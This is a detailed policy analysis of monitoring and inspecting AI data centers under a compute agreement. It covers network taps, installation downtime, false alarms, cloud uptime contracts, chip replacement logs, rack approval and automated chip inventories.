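Amodo's pilot combines network taps with recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200 GPUs. It uses DiFR, a method for checking a model's answers against those of a trusted copy despite small numerical differences. The firm is also working on tap design, power analysis, network traffic fingerprinting, and ways to prove that a chip's memory has been erased.

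Lucid is testing verification methods on racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster, while a government-funded team tries to defeat those methods. The team controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including the failures, so its results should be more informative than a company's own demonstration.

Amodo's article gives no test results for either project and no figures for how much the equipment slows the chips. The scale is also small, since a rack of H200s typically holds a few dozen GPUs and a frontier training run uses tens of thousands. Both projects use older chips than Reflection used to train Beam, which ran on 72-chip racks where much of the traffic stays inside the rack.

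None of these projects has yet shown what happens when technicians add taps to a frontier cluster during a training run, or whether the equipment slows thousands of chips that must stay synchronized. It would also take months of continuous use to learn how often the devices fail or raise false alarms. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes small demonstrations that are still being planned.

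### Installing during construction

Installing monitoring equipment costs much less while the data center is being built. Technicians have to connect and test every rack before use anyway, so they can fit a tap or meter without stopping any work. The designers can leave enough light in the fiber links for a splitter and set aside a room, power and cooling for the trusted machines.

Construction is also a good time for both sides to check the equipment. Baker and colleagues recommend that the inspected country scan the devices for hidden functions and take some of them apart. This takes time, but an empty hall contains no customer data or models for a faulty device to expose. They also note that the IAEA checks building plans during construction to make sure a nuclear site has no hidden rooms. Inspectors could do the same at a data center.

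At a working site, technicians have to install monitoring equipment while working around running jobs, in racks that may not have room for it. The best time to install it is during a planned stop, such as Reflection's relaunch of its Beam run, when technicians could have added some taps. Some equipment will also need changes when the operator buys a new generation of hardware.

Preparing early would cost little even if no agreement followed. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues list faster development of verification technology as one of seven areas for US government action. They aren't certain that slowing AI would be worthwhile, but argue that their preferred approach would be impossible to carry out later without preparation now. Spare fiber and an empty room would fit that reasoning, because the operator could use both for other purposes.

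### Fitting taps one section at a time

Suppose an operator has to fit taps to the cables leaving each of about 1,390 racks at a 100,000-chip site. Five crews work around the clock, each taking half an hour per rack, and the operator tests the racks for three hours before using them again. These figures are assumptions, because nobody has timed this work on a large cluster.

With a full shutdown, the crews need 139 hours. Testing and restarting the training run bring the total to 143 hours, or about six days. Fifty crews could finish in 18 hours, but few sites could find that many trained people or give them all room to work.

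The operator could instead divide the site into 20 sections of 5,000 chips and keep the training run going on 19 of them. Crews would need seven hours for each section, and testing would take three more. The operator would then restart the run, swapping in the finished section for the next one due for work.

Changing sections need not add restarts. At Meta's failure rate, a run on 12,500 servers would be interrupted about every 50 minutes, so the operator could wait for the next interruption and change sections then.

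| Method | Time to finish | Chip-hours lost | Share of a 90-day run | Cost at $3 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown, five crews | 6 days | 14.3 million | 6.6% | $43 million |
| Full shutdown, 50 crews | 18 hours | 1.8 million | 0.8% | $5.4 million |
| Section by section, with a special one-hour restart for each change | 9 days | 2.8 million | 1.3% | $8.4 million |
| Section by section, changing during restarts that happen anyway | 9 days | 1.1 million | 0.5% | $3.2 million |

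Working section by section loses far fewer chip-hours than a full shutdown with the same crews, because only 5 percent of the chips are idle at a time. If the work took two hours per rack instead of half an hour, the method with the smallest loss would lose a little over 3 million chip-hours, while a full shutdown with five crews would last more than three weeks. The section method would be easier still at a site that mainly serves customers, because it wouldn't require restarting a large job.

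Even so, the equipment wouldn't save computing time compared with ordinary visits. Opening 300 four-chip servers for four hours each loses only about 4,800 chip-hours, and the smallest loss from any installation in the table is more than 200 times that. Taps are useful because they can provide evidence about what the chips have computed, which inspectors can't get by opening a server and checking its serial numbers.

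### Monitoring or switching off

The comparison changes if the alternative to monitoring is a closed data center. David (in Somerville) expects that a training pause agreed before the tools are ready would close data centers.

At $3 per chip-hour, a 100,000-chip site that stayed off for a year would lose $2.6 billion in computing. It would save perhaps $50 million in electricity if it used 100 megawatts and paid $60 per megawatt-hour. Installing taps section by section and reserving 1 percent of the chips for recomputation would cost about $30 million in computing time over the same year. The $3 price might fall during a pause, since chips that had been training models could serve customers instead, but it would have to fall very far before closing the site became cheaper than monitoring it.

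This argument holds only if there is no simpler way to keep a site open. Slow links between groups of chips might be simpler, since they need less new technology than taps or recomputation. Inspectors could check the cables in person, and cameras could show whether anyone had changed them.

Other researchers would change the chips. More than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of perhaps ten years in an October 2026 working paper, and Nautilus interviewed two of them for *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Manufacturers would switch from chips that can train new models to chips that can only run existing ones, so new data centers would need less monitoring. The training chips already in use would still need monitoring, removal or some limit on their connections.

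If the agreement allowed training up to a limit, the alternative to monitoring equipment would be visits, records and interviews while the runs continued, rather than closing the site. The equipment would be worth its cost only if it caught violations that these methods would miss.

### Failures and false alarms

Some monitoring devices can fail without stopping a training run. If a clamp-on power meter breaks, the rack keeps working. If the computer that reads a passive network tap loses power, the original signal still gets through. In either case, the inspectors lose some evidence, and a technician can replace the device during the next restart.

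A failed active tap breaks the link it is monitoring, which would probably stop a pretraining run. Equipment built to enforce the rules could do more damage. Some FlexHEG designs put the chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with the enclosure. If each enclosure did this by mistake once every 100 years, a site with 100,000 of them would lose about 1,000 chips a year, worth $30 million at $30,000 each, and a large run would have almost three extra interruptions a day.

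False alarms are harder to manage because the device still works. If each of 1,390 rack monitors raised one false alarm every ten years, the site would have about 34 in a 90-day run. The cost would depend on what the agreement required after an alarm:

- Isolating the rack for 24 hours would cost about 59,000 chip-hours in total, or 0.03 percent of the run, if the operator changed racks during restarts that were happening anyway.
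- Stopping the run for an hour each time would cost 1.6 percent.
- Closing the site for 24 hours each time would cost 34 days, or 38 percent.

With one monitor per chip and the same false alarm rate, the site would have about 27 false alarms a day, too many for any operator to train a model if each one stopped the run.

False alarms from monitoring equipment would be easier to tolerate under a pause on training. If they closed a site for a month each year, it could still serve customers for the other 11 months, which is much better than staying closed all year. Under an agreement that allowed training, the same alarms could make monitoring far more disruptive than inspectors' visits.

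An agreement can reduce this risk by separating the devices that detect violations from the power to stop the chips. Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI chips together, would eventually combine them. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says the plan's software would let either country halt the chips at any time. The article offers a guess that the plan's chip regulations together might raise chip prices by a few percent, but doesn't estimate the cost of a mistaken halt.

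Baker and colleagues suggest safeguards for systems that can halt chips. One is to require several parties to approve any halt. Another is to use chips that need regular permission to keep working, but let the inspected country grant that permission while the other side watches the requests. The watching country would see requests from a large group of undeclared chips but couldn't stop a legitimate run by refusing permission.

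They also recommend that the inspected country keep backup machines in secure locations to grant chips permission to run. Without backups, a rival could stop every chip in the country by sabotaging a few machines, and an ordinary hardware failure might do the same.

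## Uptime commitments to customers

A company that rents out computers usually promises its customers that the service will be available for a stated share of each month, and offers a remedy if it isn't. If inspectors switch off rented machines, they use up the downtime that this commitment allows for failures and repairs. The big cloud providers' standard terms allow minutes or hours of downtime a month, while the long contracts behind the largest AI clusters can allow days.

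### How providers measure uptime

Providers take the minutes in the month, subtract the minutes of downtime, and divide the result by the minutes in the month. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so the common levels leave this much room:

| Promised uptime | Downtime allowed in a 30-day month |
|---|---|
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes |
| 99.9% | 43 minutes |
| 99.5% | 3.6 hours |
| 99% | 7.2 hours |

A 24-hour stop leaves 96.7 percent and a 96-hour stop leaves 86.7 percent, so either would miss every level in the table.

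These contracts define downtime narrowly. Under AWS's *Amazon Compute Service Level Agreement* (2022), which covers virtual servers rented from Amazon's cloud division, a server is down when it has no external connectivity. Google Cloud's *Compute Engine Service Level Agreement (SLA)* also counts the loss of a server's storage, but excludes interruptions shorter than a minute. Neither agreement counts the time a training job takes to restart. If an inspection crashed a customer's job without disconnecting its servers, the customer might lose an hour of training while its measured uptime stayed at 100 percent.

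If the site's outside link were cut, a pretraining job could carry on, but every server behind the link would count as down. A technician needs about two minutes to fit a network tap, and an outage of that length would use less than 5 percent of the downtime allowed each month under a 99.9 percent uptime commitment.

The strictest uptime commitments apply only to customers who spread their servers over several locations. AWS divides each region into isolated locations called availability zones. Its 99.99 percent commitment covers customers with servers in at least two zones, and it counts downtime only when all of those servers are unreachable at once. Inspectors could close one zone for a week without breaching the commitment, though a customer split evenly between two zones would lose access to half its servers. A large pretraining run usually uses servers in one location, so its owner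 would have to rely on the weaker commitment for single servers.

### What the public terms promise

CoreWeave, a cloud provider that specializes in AI chips, promises less uptime than the general-purpose clouds. CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022) set uptime commitments of 99 percent for servers in one region and 99.9 percent for servers spread across regions. The table compares the three providers. Its last two columns assume that the downtime affects a single server or location and that no exclusion applies.

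| Provider | Single server or location | Spread over several | Credit after 24 hours down | Credit after 96 hours down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 99.5% | 99.99% | 30% of the month's bill | 100% |
| Google Cloud | 99.9% for most server types | 99.99% in most regions | 10% | 100% |
| CoreWeave | 99% | 99.9% | 10% | 50% |

Smaller providers and Chinese ones make similar promises. DigitalOcean commits to 99.5 percent for its GPU servers. 21Vianet's *SLA for Virtual Machines*, which covers the version of Microsoft's Azure cloud sold in China, sets 99.9 percent for a single server with fast disks.

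If a provider misses its uptime commitment, customers can get a credit against future bills, which is the only compensation these terms offer. They have to claim it within ten days at CoreWeave and 60 days at Google. AWS also doesn't charge for any hour in which a server is unreachable for more than six minutes.

Credits rise in steps, so a short inspection can cost the provider far more than the rent for the lost time. At $3 per chip-hour, a four-chip server rents for $8,640 a month. If inspectors had it opened and it was out of service for four hours, its uptime for the month would be 99.4 percent, just under AWS's threshold. The customer could then claim an $864 credit, though the rent for those four hours was only $48. For a sample of 300 such servers, the credits would come to about $260,000. The provider could avoid them by returning each server to service within three and a half hours,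 or by moving the customer to a spare first.

If a site with 100,000 chips, all rented on these terms, stopped for 24 hours, Google or CoreWeave would owe $21.6 million in credits, three times the rent for the lost day. AWS would owe about $70 million. But a customer renting 100,000 chips would negotiate its own contract, and most contracts excuse the provider from some kinds of outage.

### Whether an inspection would be excluded

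All three providers in the table, as well as DigitalOcean, exclude outages caused by events outside their reasonable control. AWS and DigitalOcean also mention force majeure, the legal term for events such as wars and natural disasters that excuse a party from its obligations. None of the four mentions inspections. If a treaty and national law compelled a provider to admit inspectors at a time the inspectors chose, the exclusion would very probably apply and the customer would get no credit.

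Some providers, including CoreWeave, also exclude maintenance announced in advance from their uptime commitments. Voltage Park's *Service Level Agreements* for rented GPU machines do the same. DigitalOcean also excludes "other scheduled interruptions", which would cover an announced inspection without DigitalOcean having to argue that the inspection was beyond its control. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Service Level Agreement* (2017) excluded maintenance, but the 2022 version no longer lists it, and neither do Google's current terms.

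CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, signed in December 2023, allows CoreWeave to suspend service without liability to comply with a "judicial or other governmental demand or order". Where the law allows, CoreWeave must tell Meta as soon as possible, so that Meta can challenge the order first. The contract separately lists "acts of government" as force majeure.

A provider that consented to an inspection without a warrant, as American chemical companies can, might have less protection because it might struggle to argue that the stop was outside its control. A company that had signed a voluntary accord would have the same difficulty. A provider's lawyers might therefore advise it to wait for the order, which would slow the inspection for reasons unrelated to the inspectors' work.

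The exclusions also leave room for disputes about how much of an outage the inspection caused. Inspectors might ask to see 20 servers, and the provider might shut down the whole hall because that is simpler. A technician might disconnect the wrong cable, or the inspectors might leave at noon and the servers not be back until midnight. In each case the customer could argue that the provider controlled at least part of the outage.

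A contract written with inspections in mind would need terms on these points:

- **Definition.** Any inspection under the agreement counts, whether or not the provider consented to it.
- **Allowance.** The exclusion covers a fixed number of hours a year, such as 48, and credits apply after that.
- **Method.** The provider offers spare or drained servers first and passes on the inspectors' notice at once, so that the customer can save a checkpoint.
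- **Responsibility.** Accidents by the provider's staff and slow restarts still count as downtime.
- **Compensation.** The customer gets a rent reduction for the lost hours, or extra time at the end of the contract.
- **Confidentiality.** The customer agrees in advance to what inspectors may see on its machines.

CoreWeave's contract with Meta limits access to Meta's data to what the service or the law requires. Without an agreed procedure, each inspection could set off a separate legal dispute about disclosure before anyone opened a server.

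### Moving work and warning customers

A provider can often use live migration to avoid interrupting ordinary cloud work. Software copies a virtual server's memory to another physical machine while the server keeps running. It then copies whatever has changed, repeating this until so little is left that it can pause the server for a moment and switch over. The customer's website stays online, and the provider can hand the old machine to a technician or an inspector.

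Most jobs on AI chips can't move this way. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of working memory, which would take about 13 seconds to copy over a 400-gigabit link. A training job rewrites much of that memory at every step, so the copying might never catch up. Pausing the job to copy it would do little harm by itself. The bigger obstacle is that AI jobs usually use the chips and the fast network cards directly, with no software layer in between that could redirect them to new hardware. The other servers in the job also hold open connections to those particular cards.

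Providers therefore ask customers to stop their work. Before a network upgrade in July 2026, Crusoe (2026), another AI cloud, warned that its servers in one region would be intermittently unavailable and recommended pausing or shutting down critical work. A training customer can save a checkpoint and wait, or restart on other machines if the provider has enough free.

CoreWeave's *Maintenance Policy* promises customers at least 24 hours' notice of planned work on critical systems, but none for emergencies or routine changes. Inspectors give Schedule 2 and 3 chemical plants at least 48 hours' notice. If they did the same for data centers, customers would get more warning of an inspection than CoreWeave has to give them of its own work. Only a challenge inspection, with 12 hours' notice, would give them less.

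Maintenance can also last longer than many inspections would. CoreWeave's *Planned Maintenance In Progress* (2026) announced a 36-hour window in October for power work at one site. Equipment was to keep running, though some of it would have had less backup power in a utility outage.

CoreWeave's contract with Meta goes further and allows one planned 48-hour window of downtime each quarter, as well as shorter windows and emergency repairs. By using all four 48-hour windows, CoreWeave could take the service down for 192 hours a year, or 2.2 percent of the time, without owing Meta anything. Two 24-hour inspections a year would fit in these windows if inspectors accepted the dates. A 96-hour inspection that needed the machines off throughout would have to be split between two quarters.

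### Delivery dates and the right to cancel

In the largest contracts, the customer can cancel part of the order if the provider delivers late or misses its uptime commitment. In September 2025 Nebius, an AI cloud company based in Amsterdam, agreed to supply Microsoft with dedicated GPUs at a new data center in Vineland, New Jersey, for about $17.4 billion over five years. According to Nebius' *Form 6-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, Nebius must deliver the capacity in batches and pay damages if they are late. If a batch is still missing after a grace period and Nebius can't offer other capacity, Microsoft may cancel that batch.

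The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal* (2026) adds details from Nebius's annual report. The deal has nine tranches, and Microsoft pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it. If Nebius misses its uptime requirements, Microsoft can take credits or cancel the tranche.

Nine equal tranches would be worth about $1.9 billion each, or roughly $1 million a day over five years. Missing a day's payment on one tranche would hardly matter to Nebius, but losing the whole tranche would be very expensive. In such a contract, the most important terms for inspections are how much downtime lets the customer cancel and whether inspection hours count toward it. Nebius hasn't published those thresholds.

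Delivery dates also complicate the plan to fit monitoring equipment during construction. If two governments took several weeks to examine each other's devices, the delay could use up the grace period. The contract would need a clause that moves the delivery date if inspectors cause the delay.

Other providers have made similar deals. TechInformed reports that IREN, a data-center company, will supply Microsoft from four sites in Childress, Texas, under a five-year contract worth about $9.7 billion. IREN also delivers in tranches, and Microsoft prepays 20 percent of each.

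Some providers also depend heavily on a few customers. Microsoft accounted for about 67 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, according to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*. OpenAI has committed to pay the company up to $6.5 billion by the end of May 2031, and Meta up to $14.2 billion by December 2031. CoreWeave warns investors in the report that failing to meet contractual requirements, or even appearing to, could harm its business.

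### Who loses when the site and the run have different owners

If a government ordered a stop at a hall that CoreWeave operates and Meta rents, CoreWeave would owe no damages under their 2023 contract. Meta would keep paying until the stop had lasted a certain period, after which it would owe nothing for the service it wasn't getting. If the stop lasted long enough, Meta could cancel and recover its prepayments. The published contract redacts the length of both periods, so outsiders can't tell whether a 24-hour inspection would last long enough to stop Meta's payments.

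If an inspection closed the data center for a day before Meta finished training its model, Meta would pay $7.2 million for 100,000 chips it couldn't use, at the assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, and the model would be late. If the closure lasted months, most of the loss would shift to CoreWeave, which would still have to pay its own bills. Lenders might share the loss. Nebius, for instance, planned to borrow against its Microsoft contract to pay for the equipment. A landlord would probably keep collecting rent unless the lease provided otherwise.

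Neither CoreWeave nor Meta can claim lost profits or the cost of interrupted business from the other. If a CoreWeave technician's mistake delayed Meta's model by a week, Meta couldn't recover the profit it lost because of the delay.

The table applies these terms, along with the usual exclusions, to four kinds of stop. No court has ruled on any of them.

| Cause of the stop | Provider's likely loss | Tenant's likely loss |
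|---|---|---|
| Government orders an inspection lasting a few hours | Staff time | Rent for idle chips, and the delay |
| Government closes the site for months | Most of the rent, and perhaps the contract | The delay, and the cost of finding other chips |
| Provider's technician causes an outage during an inspection | Credits for missed uptime | Everything beyond the credits |
| Inspectors halt a run because the tenant broke a limit | Little | Rent, the delay and possibly the run itself |

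The last row relies on a common exclusion for outages that result from the customer's own actions. How that exclusion applies is less clear if several tenants share the site. Inspectors who stop a network section to examine one tenant's run may also interrupt other tenants who haven't broken any rule. Those tenants would probably get no credits, because the inspection was outside the provider's control, and they have no contract with the tenant that caused it. An agreement could require the tenant at fault to compensate them, or it could set up a fund to do so.

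### Interrupting service to customers

Stopping a training run for a day delays the model by about a day, but stopping a service for a day leaves its users' requests unanswered, and many of those users will have gone elsewhere or given up by the next day. Providers that run models for customers therefore promise more uptime when the work can switch between locations. Google Cloud's *Cloud Run Service Level Agreement (SLA)*, which covers software that Google runs on its own servers for customers, promises 99.9 percent uptime for GPU services with backup in another zone and 99.5 percent for those without.

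Customers needn't notice an inspection if the operator moves work off a few servers at a time. Closing a whole site is more likely to affect them, depending on how much spare capacity the company has elsewhere. Suppose a company serves its users from five equal sites. If demand in the busiest hour takes up 70 percent of total capacity, the other four sites can absorb the closure by running at 87.5 percent. If demand takes up 90 percent, about 11 percent of requests in that hour will fail or wait, even with the four sites running at full capacity. Inspectors could reduce the disruption by choosing a quiet night or weekend.

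Reported revenue puts a ceiling on what such an outage could cost. In September 2026 Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Reuters relayed the report but got no response from the company. If the figure is right, OpenAI takes in about $190 million a day. No proposed inspection would stop the whole company, so the loss would be much smaller. If OpenAI ran on five equal sites, closing one for 24 hours would put at most $38 million at risk, even if none of its traffic could move. Some of that money would arrive anyway, because subscribers pay by the month and few would cancel over one bad day, but businesses that pay by usage would use less.

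A developer that rents its chips may also owe its business customers credits for downtime caused by an inspection and have no claim against its provider. This happens if the provider's terms excuse that downtime but the developer's own promises to customers don't. The developer could avoid this by putting the same inspection clause in both contracts, but customers who can't tolerate an outage would then have to pay for capacity at a second site.

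## Hardware replacement and expansion

An operator's list of its chips starts to go out of date the day inspectors receive it, because technicians replace failed parts every day and builders often keep adding data halls long after the first ones open. Operators also buy new generations of hardware, whose racks may not fit the monitoring equipment designed for the old ones.

### Sites that grow while they run

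Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had the computing power of about 300,000 H100s in June 2025, 470,000 by late December, and 690,000 by late March 2026. If Amazon had declared the site once a year, starting in June 2025, the first declaration would have covered less than half of the site's computing power by late March 2026. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, grew even faster, from the equivalent of 130,000 H100s in September 2025 to 510,000 in May 2026.

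New Carlisle isn't finished. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates its capacity at 1,037 megawatts in November 2026 and projects 1,925 megawatts by 2028. Epoch works from satellite images, permits and company statements, and says its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the actual figure about 80 percent of the time. On-site inspectors could be more accurate, but they would have to count again whenever a hall opened.

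A site can also gain computing power while its number of chips falls. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) compares two generations of Nvidia chips under the same power budget, which can support 108,000 H100s or 74,000 to 86,000 of the newer GB200s, depending on the power limit for each chip. With a limit of 960 watts, the GB200 cluster does 1.9 times as much work as the H100 cluster. A power meter at the site's grid connection wouldn't detect the change, so the declaration has to give the type of every chip as well as the number.

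Nvidia now releases a new generation of AI chips about once a year. It began shipping its Vera Rubin chips in August 2026, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (2026). GB200 racks had started shipping 17 months earlier, and the GB300, which Reflection used to train Beam, came in between.

### How long old chips stay

Company accounts give one estimate of the refresh cycle, which is how often an operator replaces or adds a generation of AI hardware. In January 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers and network equipment from six years to five, according to a filing quoted in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. It had also decided to retire some equipment early, at a cost of about $920 million in one quarter. Behind the Balance Sheet quotes Amazon's explanation that AI technology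 was developing faster. Meta lengthened its estimate to 5.5 years for most servers, according to Hudson Labs. In a 2025 comparison by theCUBE Research, Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave assumed six years, Lambda five and Nebius four.

Companies use these figures to spread the cost of a machine over time, and the figures are weak evidence of when they remove it. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) argues that AI chips stop being profitable much sooner than companies assume in their accounts. Goedecke, a blogger, collects evidence for longer lives: the head of AWS said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, and Google says it still runs eight-year-old chips at full load.

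If chips are replaced after five years, a 100,000-chip site would remove about 20,000 a year, or five racks a week. Inspectors would have to confirm that those chips went to a declared site or a scrapyard. If operators kept chips for eight years, fewer would leave each year, but several generations would run side by side, and inspectors would need suitable equipment for each.

### How many parts fail

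Operators often publish how many times a training run stopped but rarely how many chips they replaced, so the number replaced has to be estimated from indirect evidence.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes 58.7 percent of the 419 unexpected interruptions in that model's pretraining, or about 246, to GPU problems. At that rate, a 100,000-chip cluster would have about 10,000 GPU faults a year, or one for every ten GPUs.

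Many faults don't require a new part. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers two and a half years of errors on a University of Illinois system with 1,168 GPUs. Engineers could clear many errors by resetting the chip or restarting the server, and they replaced GPUs that repeatedly failed to repair their own memory. Clearing one fault took 23 hours because the server first had to finish its running jobs. Nobody had to open that server, so an inspector's seal on it would have stayed intact.

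GPU faults appear to have been less frequent in Meta's more recent job on 32,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues attribute 214 of its 678 interruptions to the GPUs' memory, processors or cooling contacts. At that rate, a 100,000-chip cluster would have about 3,300 such faults a year. In their talk *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* (2026), Nvidia engineers Hoffman and Smith describe a failure rate of 0.01 percent as a daily event once a fleet passes 10,000 GPUs. If they mean 0.01 percent a day, 100,000 chips would have 3,650 failures a year. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month in its AI clusters, and the vendor had to repair many of the failures.

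| Evidence | What it counts | Yearly total for 100,000 chips | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| US supercomputing center | GPUs replaced | 450 | 1 |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job | Interruptions due to GPU faults | 3,300 | 9 |
| IBM's AI clusters | Hardware failures, if IBM's rate is per eight-chip server | 3,000 to 7,500 | 8 to 21 |
| Llama 3 pretraining | Interruptions due to GPU faults | 10,000 | 28 |

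Only the supercomputing center counted replacements, and it had barely 1,000 GPUs. Repair records for network cards also suggest replacements are much rarer than faults. In *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026), technicians swapped the card in 2.9 percent of repair events for one make and 6.7 percent for another. If GPUs were similar, 10,000 faults would mean about 300 to 700 replacements, which is close to the supercomputing center's rate. But GPUs can fail in different ways from network cards, so 3,300 replacements a year is a safer number for planning.

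Failures are probably most frequent when hardware is new. On a cluster of early-production accelerators described in *SIGMA* (2025), the longest time a large job ran before failing rose from 24 hours in March 2025 to 80 hours in July. Part of the gain came from software that found bad servers before a job started. Inspectors could expect to find more seals broken for repairs in the months after each hardware refresh.

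### Logging each replacement

Besides the seal numbers, the log would need the time of each replacement, the server's position, the technician's name and the serial numbers of the old and new chips. Operators already record most of this in repair tickets. If the extra steps took 15 minutes per replacement, nine replacements a day would take a little over two hours of staff time, and 28 would take seven. The extra steps would not reduce computing time unless the server had to wait for an inspector.

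The removed chips are a bigger problem, because a company could report working chips as failed and move them somewhere else. Suppose a cluster really lost 450 chips a year but its operator reported 3,300. The other 2,850 could do about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at the speed Shavit assumed, slightly more than GPT-4's estimated training compute. To prevent this, technicians could put every removed chip in a sealed cage until the manufacturer confirmed a return by serial number or an inspector saw the chip. At 3,300 a year, the cage would hold about 275 chips between monthly visits. The manufacturer's service staff often do the repairs, so they would have to follow the same procedure. *SIGMA* reports that their schedules are the main limit on repair time.

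How often repairs would break each seal depends on where inspectors put the seals. RDP's *Day-2 Operations for Rack-Scale AI* explains that technicians service a liquid-cooled rack one tray at a time, using quick-release hose connectors. A GB300 rack has 18 trays of chips and nine of network switches, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026). If inspectors sealed the doors of 1,390 racks and technicians opened ten servers a day, they would break each seal two or three times a year on average. If inspectors instead sealed each of the 37,500 trays, technicians would break about a tenth of the seals in a year, and the other 26 trays in a rack would stay sealed during a repair.

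Cables fail too. Each month, 0.057 percent of the links between Alibaba's servers and rack switches failed, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). At that rate, a 100,000-chip site with one link per chip would repair about 680 links a year. If those links carried network taps, somebody would also have to check that the technician had reconnected the tap correctly.

### Approving a new rack design

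A monitoring device that fits one generation of rack may not fit the next. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) describes Nvidia's newest rack as the second generation of the same basic architecture, but with compute trays that contain no cables. A sensor that clips onto a cable inside a GB300 tray could not be attached in the new trays. Meters on the rack's power feed might be easier to reuse. Amazon, AMD and Google have their own rack designs, so inspectors would need to approve devices for several manufacturers' racks at once.

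The Amodo and Lucid prototypes are two generations behind, because Nvidia has since released Blackwell (the generation of the GB200 and GB300) and Vera Rubin. If an agreement allowed only approved combinations of rack and device, new racks might sit idle while engineers adapted the device and the other country examined it.

If an inspection delayed a 5,000-chip section by one day, the operator would lose $360,000 of computing at $3 per chip-hour. Delaying a 100,000-chip site by 90 days would lose $648 million, as much as the full cost of a 90-day run. The site would also face larger competitors when it opened. Epoch finds that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and at that pace it grows by about a third in three months.

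New hardware can arrive late even without inspections. Overheating, leaks and connection problems that emerged at the end of 2024 held up GB200 racks until the end of the first quarter of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating*. Inspectors could examine early samples of the rack during such a period, so that the two delays overlapped. If approval still took longer, the agreement could let the racks start work under cameras, seals and power meters, and have technicians add the missing monitoring device at a later planned stop. Monitoring would be weaker until then, and the owner of a new cluster might want to use it for the kind of run that the agreement limits.

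### Testing before new racks enter service

The testing period before new racks enter service is a good time for inspectors' checks and for fitting monitoring equipment. By the end of it, the operator has recorded much of what inspectors want to know. In a guide by the equipment seller RDP, testing starts with a test of two to four hours, continues with longer ones, and ends only after 48 hours without serious memory errors or dropped network links. The operator then records every GPU's serial number and firmware version. RDP also advises buyers to sign a dated acceptance certificate, which an inspector could countersign.

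RDP's schedule is advice from a seller, and large operators seldom publish their own. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that both clusters used to train a family of open language models needed an initial testing period, during which staff found badly seated cables and servers listed in the wrong order. The paper doesn't say how long the testing took. Two days is therefore best treated as a minimum.

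Even two days would be enough for a section of 5,000 chips, where five crews would need about seven hours to fit taps. The crews should finish before the 48 error-free hours begin, because adding taps afterwards would change the links that the operator had just tested. Inspectors could count the chips, open a sample of servers and attach seals in the same period.

That period may get shorter as manufacturers do more of the testing themselves. Nvidia's factories test each GB200 rack and supply an inventory file for it, which the *GB200 Rack Configuration Verification Checklist* tells customers to have before they switch the rack on. ASUS, which builds racks with Nvidia's chips, claims its software can get a GB200 or GB300 rack ready for use in about 30 minutes. If other operators reached that speed and skipped long tests on site, inspectors would do better to check racks and fit devices at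 the factory, then seal each rack for the journey.

### Automatic inventories

Software could take over much of the counting. Two Nvidia products do part of it, though the evidence for how well they work comes from Nvidia.

Nvidia's *Validating GPU Platforms with Runtime AI Inventory* (November 2026) describes a tool, created by Google, that Nvidia added to its cluster software. The tool watches Kubernetes, a widely used program for assigning jobs to servers, and records each AI job it recognizes, including the model. It used about 0.2 percent of one processor core in Nvidia's test. It lists software but doesn't count chips, and it covers only the job types it supports, in the parts of the cluster where the operator has turned it on. A company could hide a job by running it somewhere else, so an inspector would have to compare the listed jobs with the site's total chip-hours.

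Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is closer to a chip inventory. The operator installs a small program on each server, which reports the chips' condition to an Nvidia service. Once a day or on request, each chip signs a report on its firmware, and the service checks it against the values Nvidia expects and returns a pass or a fail. The program is open source, so inspectors could read its code. The signed reports work only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on the H100s and H200s that many sites will run for years.

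Installation is voluntary, and a server without the program doesn't appear on the list. Inspectors would therefore have to sample in both directions, picking 299 entries at random and finding the chips, then picking 299 chips at random in the halls and looking up their entries. If every one matched, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the entries were wrong and that fewer than 1 percent of the chips were missing from the list.

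A signed report also shows that a chip is genuine, but not where it is. A chip in a secret building could respond in place of one missing from the declared building. An inspector could test for this on a spare server by asking a technician to switch it off and checking that its chips stopped responding. Because an American company's service checks the reports, a foreign government would probably insist on comparing them itself with reference values it had checked. All of this depends on the chip's signing key staying secret, and Baker and colleagues doubt that it would on current hardware.

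### How often to update the list

Chemical companies declare their plants once a year, which works because the plants change slowly. The table shows how far a chip list would fall behind if a site doubled its computing power every seven months, the pace of the record. The New Carlisle site grew almost that fast.

| Time since last update | Unlisted H100-equivalents at a site of 100,000 | At a site of 690,000 |
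|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 330 | 2,200 |
| 1 week | 2,300 | 16,000 |
| 1 month | 10,400 | 72,000 |
| 1 year | 228,000 | 1.6 million |

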